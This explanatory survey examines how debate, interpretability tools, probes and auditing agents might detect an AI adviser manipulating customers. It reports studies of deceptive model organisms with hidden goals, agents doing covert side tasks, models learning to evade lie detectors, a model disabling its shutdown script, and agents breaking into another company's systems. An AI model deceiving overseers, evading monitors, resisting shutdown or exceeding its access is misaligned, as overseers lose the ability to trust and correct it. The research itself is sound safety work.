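1. A developer trains a model, Alice, to win debates against a copy of itself, Bob. Alice picks the position it has the best chance of defending, and Bob has to argue for the next most probable one.
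2. Each debater can cross-examine an earlier version of the other. On its second turn, for example, Bob can question a copy of Alice as it was on its first turn, and the judge sees the answers.
3. Each debater can also use interpretability tools on those earlier versions. It wins if it shows the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous reasoning.

An earlier copy makes a good witness because it hasn't seen the later arguments and can't adjust its answers to fit them. Suppose the question is which washing machine the man should buy. Alice argues for A and says that B vibrates. Bob asks the earlier copy of Alice how many owners complained, and it answers three out of 212. Bob then inspects the activations behind the vibration remark and reports that they represent a commission on A. The judge can check the number of complaints against the reviews, but has to trust Bob's report about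 the activations unless Alice disputes it.

In Hubinger's design, the debaters examine each other. An overseer investigating an adviser that is already talking to customers would need two other AIs with access to the adviser's activations, one to accuse it and one to defend it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a reason to expect that this could work, arguing that if a model knows it is behaving badly, other models should ideally be able to find and reveal that knowledge. The argument doesn't cover an adviser that talks down rival products out of habit, because there would be no such knowledge to find.

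A theoretical argument also supports using a weak judge to oversee strong debaters. Hubinger cites a proof that, with cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with limited computing time of the answer to any problem in a class called NEXP. Solutions to some of these problems may be far too long for the judge to read. But Hubinger points out that no real model is arbitrarily strong. The proof also concerns problems with a mathematically defined answer, and nobody has defined an adviser's motive that precisely.

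It is an open question whether honest debaters tend to win. Hubinger worries that some positions are harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, such as being more complicated. For example, the accusation "It wanted the commission" is short, but the reply that the prompt happened to mention a commission and the adviser was copying the style of product reviews takes longer to explain and gives an opponent more to attack.

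Another difficulty is that Bob has to argue for something it may not believe, so its activations may look deceptive only because it is following the rules. A ban on deception would need an exception for this, and Hubinger doesn't know what condition would permit Bob's arguments while ruling out real deception. An AI assigned to defend a guilty adviser would be in the same position.

Training is hard too. The debaters have to learn to inspect other models, recognise bad reasoning and expect to win by exposing it. They need examples of deception, so a developer may have to produce the deceptive models it wants to avoid. Model organisms can now supply some examples, though it is often unclear whether they hold the beliefs their makers intended. Human judges are also slow, so a developer could train a second model to predict their verdicts, but Hubinger notes that this may create its own safety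 problems.

### Rewarding an AI for exposing manipulation

In a related proposal aimed directly at manipulation, a developer would reward one AI, the critic, for persuading a person that another AI is being manipulative. The critic could use interpretability tools and a form of cross-examination that changes the task instead of asking questions.

Suppose a coding AI says it wrote a function in an odd way to make it faster, but the critic suspects the real purpose was to leave a security hole. The critic sets the same task again in a slightly altered program, where the odd function would be just as fast but would leave no hole. If the coding AI now writes the function normally, its stated reason was probably false. Giving the man a concrete floor is a test of the same kind. To avoid detection across many such tests, a model has to follow one consistent rule that it expects will eventually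 let a security hole through, which is much harder than misbehaving whenever it sees a chance.

The weak point is that rewarding the critic for persuading people gives it a reason to argue that the adviser is guilty even when it isn't, and if the adviser can manipulate the judge, the critic can too. The developer would have to include cases with known answers and penalise false accusations. Even then, the critic's training would cover only disputes that people can settle, and an advanced AI could hide a flaw in an argument too long for anyone to follow.

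One suggested defence is to deliberately train AIs to manipulate people, have other AIs describe the techniques the manipulative AIs discover, and train a detector for each technique. If the descriptions are clear enough, people can check a random sample of the detectors' work. But the project would also produce a catalogue of techniques that work on people, which a salesman could use to manipulate customers as easily as an overseer could use it to detect manipulation.

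### Questioning a model while changing it

A judge might trust the evidence more if it came from the adviser's own answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine an "open-model surgery" in which researchers talk to a model while they remove connections inside it or strengthen some of its activations, then ask it to explain what changed. They compare this to the way brain surgeons keep a patient awake and talking to map what each area does.

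If the model is deceptive, the procedure becomes more like an interrogation in which the police can immediately check each claim against physical evidence. For example, an investigator suppresses the adviser's representation of the commission, and the vibration remark disappears. The investigator then asks the adviser why. If it answers that the commission never mattered, that answer contradicts the result of the test, and a judge can see the contradiction without knowing what an activation is.

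However, an honest adviser might give the same wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added two numbers, though nobody suspects it of hiding its method. Before treating the contradiction as a sign of dishonesty, the investigator should ask an honest adviser the same questions and count how often it contradicts itself.

Kim and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. They concede that their general approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so methods that don't need the model's help may be better for high-stakes safety work. The results also depend on who asks the questions, which makes them hard to reproduce. They suggest having the model write a summary at the end of the conversation so that other people have something to examine. In a case of suspected manipulation, the judge would need the full record, because the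 model under suspicion would have written the summary.

### Checking the AI that presents the evidence

In all these arrangements, the judge may have to rule on technical claims without being able to check them. If the debaters disagree about what an active feature represents, the judge may side with the better speaker. Both debaters may also manipulate the judge. Two copies of one model are likely to use the same tricks, so neither would gain much by pointing them out. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) warns that an AI that labels features may also mislead the people who rely on its labels.

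A presenter can also be wrong without intending to mislead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that these analysis agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

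Cross-examination helps most when it turns a technical claim into one the judge can check without technical knowledge. For example, a judge can count the reviews that mention vibration, or read what the adviser recommends to a man with a concrete floor. Cross-examination helps less when the dispute is about what an activation means.

For those disputes, the two sides could use tools built by different groups from different data. If the accuser's probe and the defender's verbal descriptions agree, the result is harder to blame on one group's choices. However, both readings would still come from the same set of activations.

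The best safeguard is probably to test the presenter and its tools on cases whose answers the judge already knows, mixed in with the real ones. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), for example, elicited systematic lies from 38 models and examined SAE features in some of them. Most features automatically labelled as related to deception stayed inactive during known lies, and the labelled features also failed steering tests. A judge told that no deception feature was active might have taken this as a sign of innocence. The combined activity of unlabelled features did carry a useful signal, so the problem may have been more with the labels than with the activations. A presenter that can recognise the planted cases could behave well only on those, which is a reason to draw them from real conversations where possible.

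### How often a flag is right

Even an honest presenter with a good detector can mislead a judge who doesn't ask how common manipulation is. Suppose a detector of manipulation matches the axial probe's 94% recall and 3% false-positive rate on denials of a hidden goal, and one in 1,000 of an adviser's turns is manipulative. The detection rates are generous, since nobody has measured such rates for a detector of manipulation, and the one-in-1,000 figure is invented, since nobody knows how often advisers manipulate.

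In 100,000 turns there would be 100 manipulative ones, of which the detector would flag 94. It would also flag 3% of the 99,900 innocent turns, which is 2,997. The chance that a flag is right is therefore

$$\frac{94}{94 + 2{,}997} \approx 3\%.$$

A judge who hears that the detector catches 94% of manipulative turns could easily mistake that for a 94% chance that a flagged turn is manipulative.

Now suppose the overseer runs a second check with the same rates on every flagged turn. If its errors have nothing to do with those of the first, it will confirm about 88 of the 94 manipulative turns and about 90 of the 2,997 innocent ones:

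$$\frac{88}{88 + 90} \approx 50\%.$$

A third independent check would raise this to about 97%, at the cost of missing about 17 of the original 100 manipulative turns.

The calculation fails if the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose an innocent turn flagged by the first check has a 50% chance of being flagged by the second, perhaps because the adviser was explaining a sales trick and both tools respond to the subject. The second check would then flag about 1,500 innocent turns along with the 88 manipulative ones, so less than 6% of the turns flagged by both would be manipulative. Two probes trained on similar examples could easily share this many errors, and so could a probe and a description that come from the same activation. A rerun without the commission is a better second check because it measures what the adviser does when the facts change.

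How common manipulation is among the turns being checked matters just as much. If a complaint is reliable enough that one in ten of the turns it points to is manipulative, a single flag from the same detector is right about 78% of the time. An overseer should therefore give a flag much less weight when it comes from screening every conversation than when it comes from investigating a specific complaint. The false-positive rate also has to be measured on conversations similar to the one under review. A detector that flags 3% of honest answers about hidden goals might flag 20% of honest sales talk.

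### A case file for one remark

A judge needs to see the evidence in a form that shows its gaps. One way is to give the judge a file containing the transcript, the exact claim, the raw scores beside those of control cases, the readable description, the causal test and the best innocent explanation. The table gives an example for the vibration remark, with invented details.

| Part of the file | Entry |
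|---|---|
| Transcript | The full conversation, the operator's prompt and the reviews the adviser had looked up. The prompt mentions a 4% commission on A. Three of 212 reviews of B mention vibration, and so do nine of 240 reviews of A. |
| Claim | The adviser mentioned vibration to put the man off B and earn the commission, although it did not believe that B was the worse machine for his flat. |
| Raw scores against controls | A probe for the commission scored 0.81 at the word "vibration". In 200 control conversations, where the adviser earned the same commission on both machines, 12 scored at least as high. |
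| Readable description | The investigator chose five tokens in advance. The descriptions of four mention turning a buyer away from a rival product. The fifth mentions a landlord, who appears nowhere in the conversation. None mentions keeping the commission secret. |
| Causal test | 100 reruns under each of six conditions, with the counts in the next table. |
| Best innocent explanation | The adviser adds a caveat about any machine it doesn't recommend, as many product reviews do. It represented the commission only because the prompt mentioned one. |

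The causal test counts how often the adviser recommended A and how often it made the remark about B.

| Condition | Recommended A | Said B vibrates |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 94 | 71 |
| Commission removed from the prompt | 58 | 14 |
| Commission moved from A to B | 12 | 5 |
| The man has a concrete floor | 93 | 18 |
| Commission direction suppressed | 66 | 27 |
| Control direction suppressed | 92 | 69 |

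If the vibration remark were just a habit, as the innocent explanation holds, the adviser would make it about as often when recommending A with or without the commission. In the original condition, it made the remark in roughly three-quarters of the answers recommending A. At that rate, the 58 recommendations of A made with the commission removed should have included about 44 remarks, but they included only 14. The reruns with a concrete floor offer further evidence. If the adviser dropped the vibration remark in 49 of them but found another fault in B, such as the price of spare parts, then it was looking for an objection that would suit this customer.

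The evidence that the commission influenced the advice is strong, mostly because of the reruns. The probe score alone would have been weak evidence, since 6% of the controls matched it. The review counts suggest that the adviser had no good reason to think B was worse, but the commission in the prompt may have changed what the adviser believed about the machines. Nothing in the file shows that the adviser represented hiding the commission from the man. A finding of manipulation requires evidence for all five parts of the charge, so the judge shouldn't make one yet. The judge could still find that the advice depended on a payment the adviser hadn't mentioned, which may be enough to support the man's complaint.

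The order of work affects how far a judge can trust such a file. Whoever defends the adviser should write the innocent explanation before anyone runs the causal test, so that they have to predict the results and can't fit the explanation to them. The file should also list every probe and rerun the investigator tried. The judge should read a fluent description after the transcript and the scores, because it is the easiest part to remember and probably the least reliable.

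### Do people judge better with this evidence?

No published experiment appears to have compared human judges who had interpretability evidence with judges who had only the transcript. The case for showing people a model's internal activity therefore depends on an untested assumption about how they will use it.

The closest human data come from a much simpler task than deciding whether an adviser manipulated somebody. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people saw several text passages and had to pick the one that did not belong with a given feature. They were right 65% of the time on average across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the other passages were among those that activated the feature most strongly. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, ranked the features much as the human scores did (correlation 0.85), so an AI could help to weed out features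 that people would find unreadable.

Researchers could run a direct experiment by building advisers with known aims and showing transcripts of the same conversations to three groups of judges. One group would see only the transcript, another would also see the real case file, and the third would also see a file whose descriptions came from an unrelated conversation. The third group matters because technical-looking evidence may make people more confident whatever it contains. If judges convicted as often with mismatched descriptions as with real ones, the evidence would be persuading them regardless of whether it was relevant to the case.

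### Who can look inside

The transcript and some of the reruns require only the operator's prompt and ordinary use of the adviser. Probe scores, descriptions and steering require access to the model's activations. For the most capable commercial models, only the developer has that access, so the company whose model is under suspicion decides who else may examine it in these ways.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should examine the material and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside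 evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

METR still has no access to customer data or model architecture. An evaluator with the same limits might be able to test an AI adviser thoroughly on invented customers but not read the conversation that led to a complaint. The man who complained would have to supply his own copy, and someone would then have to run it through the same version of the model to recreate the activations.

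OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a passage saying that, depending on the task, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. Each assessor's agreement determines whether it can look at activations.

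Transluce's remit is the closest to manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and use some of their own tools, but the published terms don't mention activations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

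Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internals of models during training. ITPro reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it finds. The assessor whose published remit includes manipulation has no stated access to activations.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will test, among other claims, OpenAI's claim that it could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to work against its developers. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their terms fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

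Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

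Access doesn't guarantee that a judge outside the company will see the evidence, because evidence of risk can also be a trade secret. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports.

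This has already happened in an assessment of something else, the speed of AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that it had relied on redacted material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help others speed up.

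A case file about manipulation could lose its most useful parts in the same way. The probe's training data, the choice of layer and the steering directions might all count as confidential, leaving only the readable description. The judge would then see the part that is easiest to believe without the material needed to check it.

A blind test would get around some of this secrecy. An outside evaluator could take a few hundred conversations in which it knows whether the adviser had a hidden aim, add the suspect conversation unmarked, and send them all to the developer. The developer would run its tools on every conversation and return the scores. The evaluator could then calculate the recall and false-positive rate on the known cases and see where the suspect conversation's score falls among them, without receiving the model's weights.

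## What internal evidence adds to the transcript

Reading the transcript closely or asking the adviser a few questions takes far less work than analysing its activations, so internal evidence is worth using only if it leads to better verdicts. Several studies have tested whether it does, using AI monitors and AI auditors in place of human judges.

### Probes against an AI that reads the transcript

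Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes they had trained on FIBS with AI monitors that read text. The agents being monitored did ordinary jobs in simulated computer systems, and in some runs the researchers also told them to carry out a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. The SHADE-Arena tests had 14 scenarios and 700 runs, and the BashArena tests had 628 tasks and 3,140 runs.

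An AI judge identified the step at which each agent began its side task. That step and all later ones counted as guilty, and all other steps, including those in runs without a side task, counted as innocent. The probe gave each step a contrast score based on a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The text monitor read everything the agent had done up to that step and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

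The best probe slightly outperformed the best text monitor, with an AUROC of 98.7% against 97.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% against 97.6% on BashArena. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the gap was much wider on one agent, Qwen3.5-397B, where the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the guilty steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model.

The two results are compatible because AUROC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. A 25-point advantage in recall that existed only at false-positive rates below 1% would add 0.25 points to AUROC. The recall figure is more useful for screening. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, an honest agent that takes 100 steps would set off one false alarm on average.

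The comparison favours the probes in some ways. The monitors could not see the agent's instructions, but the activations the probes read could carry traces of the order to do a side task. Kumar's probes similarly responded to orders to lie. Counting the steps before the side task as innocent partly guards against this, because a probe that detected only the order would flag those steps too. But a shopping adviser that learned to favour a sponsor during training may have no such order in its context.

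Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried three commercial models as monitors, including Claude Opus 5.5. The providers' systems blocked many of the requests, and these monitors did worse than the best open ones. It is unknown how well they would have done without the blocking.

None of the monitors in the main comparison read the agent's chain of thought. The researchers left it out because they expect the reasoning of future models to become less informative. That may be sensible, but an overseer who can read the reasoning today cannot conclude from these results that a probe would do better.

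A company would probably use a probe alongside its text monitor, so it also matters whether the two catch different cases. Suppose the monitor catches 70 of 100 guilty steps and the probe catches 60. If their errors are unrelated, the probe will catch 18 of the 30 that the monitor missed, for a total of 88. If the probe catches only steps that the monitor also caught, it adds only false alarms.

Parrack and colleagues (2025) studied how much probes add to a black-box monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite that work as finding probes at least as effective as black-box monitors on many tasks, but they describe the evidence from such comparisons as mixed. In their own result for Qwen3.5-397B, the probe catches 25 percentage points more of the guilty steps than the monitor does, so at least a quarter of all guilty steps are ones the probe catches and the monitor misses.

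Probes also take orders of magnitude less compute to run than the monitor. Even if a probe performed only as well as the monitor, a company could use it to check every step and run the monitor only on the suspicious ones.

### Simply asking the model

An even cheaper method is to ask the model whether it told the truth and look at how confident it is in its answer. After "Did you respond truthfully?", Hollinsworth and colleagues computed

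$$\text{self-report} = \ln p(\text{"No"}) - \ln p(\text{"Yes"}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each reply. Suppose the adviser has lied about the stock and gives "No" a probability of 20% and "Yes" 80%. Its score is $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.4. If the figures in an honest conversation are 2% and 98%, the score is about −3.9. The adviser would usually answer "Yes" in both conversations, but the higher score in the first gives it away.

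On the eight model organisms with hidden goals, the self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe. The self-report needed no training, but it did less well on other tests. When a planted answer key had changed a model's exam answers, the two methods were about equally good on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, but the probe did better on three other models. On the agents with side tasks, the best probe caught more than the self-report at a false-positive rate of 1%.

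Self-report requires the model's answer probabilities, which a transcript does not contain. An overseer without them could roughly estimate them by asking the question 100 times and counting the replies, provided the model answers without reasoning first. Because the method relies on the model's own answers, a model that had learned to answer "Yes" with complete confidence would defeat it, though its activations might still represent the lie.

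The hidden-goal test also provides little evidence about whether activations add anything to the chain of thought. To be sure of their labels, the researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not, so that monitor would have scored 100% on the same examples. The probe's result does show that the activations still contain much of the information after the written reasoning is removed.

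### Looking for a hidden motive

A probe is useful when the overseer already knows what to look for, but an auditor often starts with only some unexplained odd behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA helps in that situation, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive.

The model had first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use various tools. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting errors in the grading,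 not just list its odd behaviours.

According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs gave no reliable improvement, because they had no feature for the motive behind the habits.

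A success rate of 13% is low for one attempt, but an auditor can try again. If attempts were independent, ten attempts with an NLA would produce at least one success about 75% of the time, compared with at most 26% without one. The auditor would then have to pick the right explanation out of ten reports that were mostly wrong.

Some features of the experiment probably helped the NLA. It read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the motive would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so it started with what the target had learned from the Oxford documents. It may sometimes have mentioned the study because of that training rather than the activations it was reading.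 Such mentions would still help an auditor, but they would be weaker evidence of what the model was representing as it wrote the recipe. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

The NLA's benefit also depended on which data the auditor could search. When the auditor could search only the collection that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The auditor did worse when it could search all the training data, because it looked mainly in the later stages of training, and the NLA did help in that case. A developer with good search tools may therefore gain less from an NLA than an outside overseer who has access to the model's activations but not its training data.

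### A test on 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Some of the behaviours are close to manipulation, such as steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

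The researchers then added white-box tools one at a time: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words. The average effect depended on how the target had been trained.

| How the target learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing the behaviour | From examples of replies that reveal nothing | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
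| From example conversations | From examples of replies that reveal nothing | Roughly none |
| From documents describing the behaviour | From those replies and from confessions to avoid | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | From those replies and from confessions to avoid | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so losses on some almost cancel out gains on others. Hollinsworth and colleagues are therefore right that the white-box tools gave no uplift on average, but the tools helped in particular cases. For one of the models that criticised proposals to regulate AI, the auditor identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles.

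Two black-box methods scored 15 out of 16 on the same model, and black-box methods were also the best overall. In these methods, another AI wrote varied prompts and the auditor read how the target continued them. Asking the target to continue plain text raised the success rate to 58.0%, making it write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and supplying the first words of its reply gave 51.6%. These methods don't require activations, but they need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window provides.

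One target praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When it had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor a clue to the trigger. No white-box tool helped with that behaviour. An overseer could similarly have the shopping adviser write customers' messages and check whether they contain a detail, such as a tight deadline, that sets off its sales tactics.

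Useful evidence did not always lead the auditor to the right answer. On a model that cheated in programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults. A judge should therefore be wary of any confession obtained by steering.

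Sheshadri and colleagues did not test NLAs, so their results do not contradict those from the auditing game. The two studies also measured different things. *AuditBench* focuses on what the model does. In the auditing game, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found, but it helped them see why the model behaved that way. If this pattern holds, internal evidence may be more valuable in a manipulation case than in a general audit, because the judge can already see from the transcript that the adviser mentioned vibration and needs to know why. So far, the evidence for this pattern comes from one model with one implanted motive.

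### How reliable could internal evidence become?

FAR.AI, the non-profit behind FIBS, is optimistic. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), it argues that white-box methods are "a more promising path" than having one AI read another's output. It illustrates the weaknesses of text monitoring with models it trained for the purpose:

- A Gemma model judged the safety of answers accurately, except when it had itself given help with biological weapons. It called those answers perfectly safe.
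- Another model cheated on a programming problem by writing code that worked only for the test case. It added a confident justification, and a weaker monitor accepted this despite an explicit warning to look for that trick.
- A third model always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions. It denied having a hidden goal unless the questioner gave a password.

FAR.AI's main argument is that strategic deception probably requires a model to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it, because the model has to lie only when it expects to get away with it and be able to justify itself afterwards. A probe can use those representations without being as capable as the model it examines. A linear probe also has no goals, so a deceptive model cannot persuade it to collude.

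The three models show that text monitoring can fail in these ways, but not that it often does. Someone who compared the third model's physics answers with its other answers could have found the repeated word without looking at activations. FAR.AI acknowledges that a probe may detect the wrong thing, and that probes may adapt less well to new situations than monitors built on models with broad knowledge of the world. It called for much larger and more varied datasets to address this, and FIBS is one such dataset.

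Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, is more sceptical. He no longer thinks that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can fake its words but would struggle to fake its thoughts. Nanda agrees that an AI can fake its words, but argues that interpretability has problems just as deep. Its tools miss things, and researchers have no correct account of a model's thinking to check them against. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent, because an auditor who understood 99% of a model could not rule out deception in the rest.

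Nanda is similarly pessimistic about black-box methods for AI far more capable than people, but he does not want to give up on either approach. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and said that safety needs a portfolio of methods. On this view, a probe is worth having if it makes different mistakes from a text monitor, even if it does not perform better overall. He also expects interpretability to be better at showing that a model is misaligned than at showing that it is aligned.

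His team has changed its research accordingly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on problems where researchers can measure whether a method helps with safety. Its approach includes trying the simplest method first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown had priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

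*AuditBench* supports the advice to start with simple methods, since the best results came from well-chosen prompts. FIBS supports both FAR.AI's confidence in probes and Nanda's more modest case for them as an extra check that takes little compute. The auditing game fits Nanda's view of interpretability as a source of explanations to test by other means, because the NLA suggested a motive that other tools had mostly missed, but did so in at most 15% of attempts.

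FAR.AI and Nanda both recommend combining methods, but they disagree about how far detection can improve. FAR.AI thinks a reliable lie detector could turn alignment into something like an ordinary engineering problem, in which developers find failures and fix them. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce a detector that reliable. Experiments on today's models cannot settle this disagreement, which is about much more capable ones. The experiments do support his warning about proving a negative, since an auditor posing as a free user would have found almost nothing wrong with the Bird Labs organism.

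### When the words are the same

Internal evidence should matter most when a guilty model and an innocent one would write the same thing. In the clearest example so far, the axial probe almost perfectly distinguished two model organisms that gave the same denial. The vibration remark is a similar case, but it may be true, so a lie detector might not help.

A probe can also help when the judge does not know the facts. In their test on politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues assumed an overseer whose only AI monitors repeat the same falsehoods as the model under examination. Such a monitor would find nothing wrong with the answers, but a probe can still flag them because it compares what the model wrote with what the model represents internally. A probe could likewise flag a false claim about spin speeds made to a judge who knows nothing about washing machines, but it will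 miss the claim if the adviser believes it.

Internal evidence also helps when a model doesn't write down some of its reasoning. In one run of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test. But an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An overseer who saw only the transcript might credit the model with good values. The description gives the overseer a reason to check whether the model would behave as well in a scenario it believed was real.

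Rerunning a conversation with changed facts can also expose unwritten reasoning without access to activations. In the invented case file, the adviser mentioned vibration in 71 of 100 reruns with the commission and 14 of 100 without it. If removing the commission never causes the remark, about 57 of the 71 remarks, or 80%, depended on the commission, and the adviser would have made the other 14 anyway. The reruns cannot show which group the man's conversation belongs to. Activations from that conversation might, but nobody has yet shown that a tool can tell the two groups apart.

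## What happens when the detector is used in training

Suppose a developer's detector catches an AI shopping adviser manipulating customers. The developer can keep the detector out of training and use it as an independent check. The developer then looks for the cause, fixes it, retrains the adviser and runs the detector on the result. Alternatively, the developer can use the detector in training and lower the adviser's reward whenever the detector flags it. This takes less investigation, but the penalty depends on whether the detector raises a flag, not on whether the adviser manipulated anyone.

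| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser manipulates | Penalty | No penalty |
| The adviser is honest | Penalty (a false alarm) | No penalty |

Training makes behaviour more likely when it gets more reward, so the penalty makes the adviser less likely to be flagged. The adviser can become honest or manipulate people in ways the detector misses, and either change avoids the penalty equally well. If the developer also rewards sales, and manipulation sells more machines, unflagged manipulation gets the most reward.

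A check that stays outside training doesn't create this incentive. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes a hypothetical developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. Suppose that, out of 100 models, a test passes nine of the ten aligned ones and nine of the 90 misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are then aligned, five times the original share. If the developer instead trains every model until it passes, passing is very little evidence of alignment. According to the same post, a weak test achieves little even as an outside check. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

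### When a lie detector produced honesty, and when it produced evasion

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether models trained with a lie detector become honest or learn to evade it. The paper assumes a company that can afford only a few careful graders, while its cheaper graders prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to the lie. The company uses a lie detector to choose which replies the careful graders see.

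The researchers built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a true reply and a false one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. Simulated graders valued a true reply at 1, a lie the detector missed at 2 and a lie it caught at −1.

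The researchers then trained models on these judgements with two common methods. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of replies without generating its own. The table shows three of the resulting models.

| Training method | Detector's recall | Replies that were lies |
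|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly to more than 85% of replies once the detector's recall dropped below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

A little arithmetic shows that the GRPO models were not lying at random. If the detector's recall is $r$, a lie picked at random earns on average

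$$2(1-r) - r = 2 - 3r,$$

which is more than the 1 earned by telling the truth only if $r$ is below a third. At 57% recall, a random lie earns about 0.3. A model that lied in 93% of its replies could do well only by telling mostly the lies that the detector misses, and nearly all of its replies did score below the detector's threshold.

The third factor was how closely training held the model to its starting point. GRPO usually penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which in this case was fairly honest. When the detector's recall was about 70%, a strong drift penalty pushed lying towards zero, but with a weak one about 90% of replies were undetected lies.

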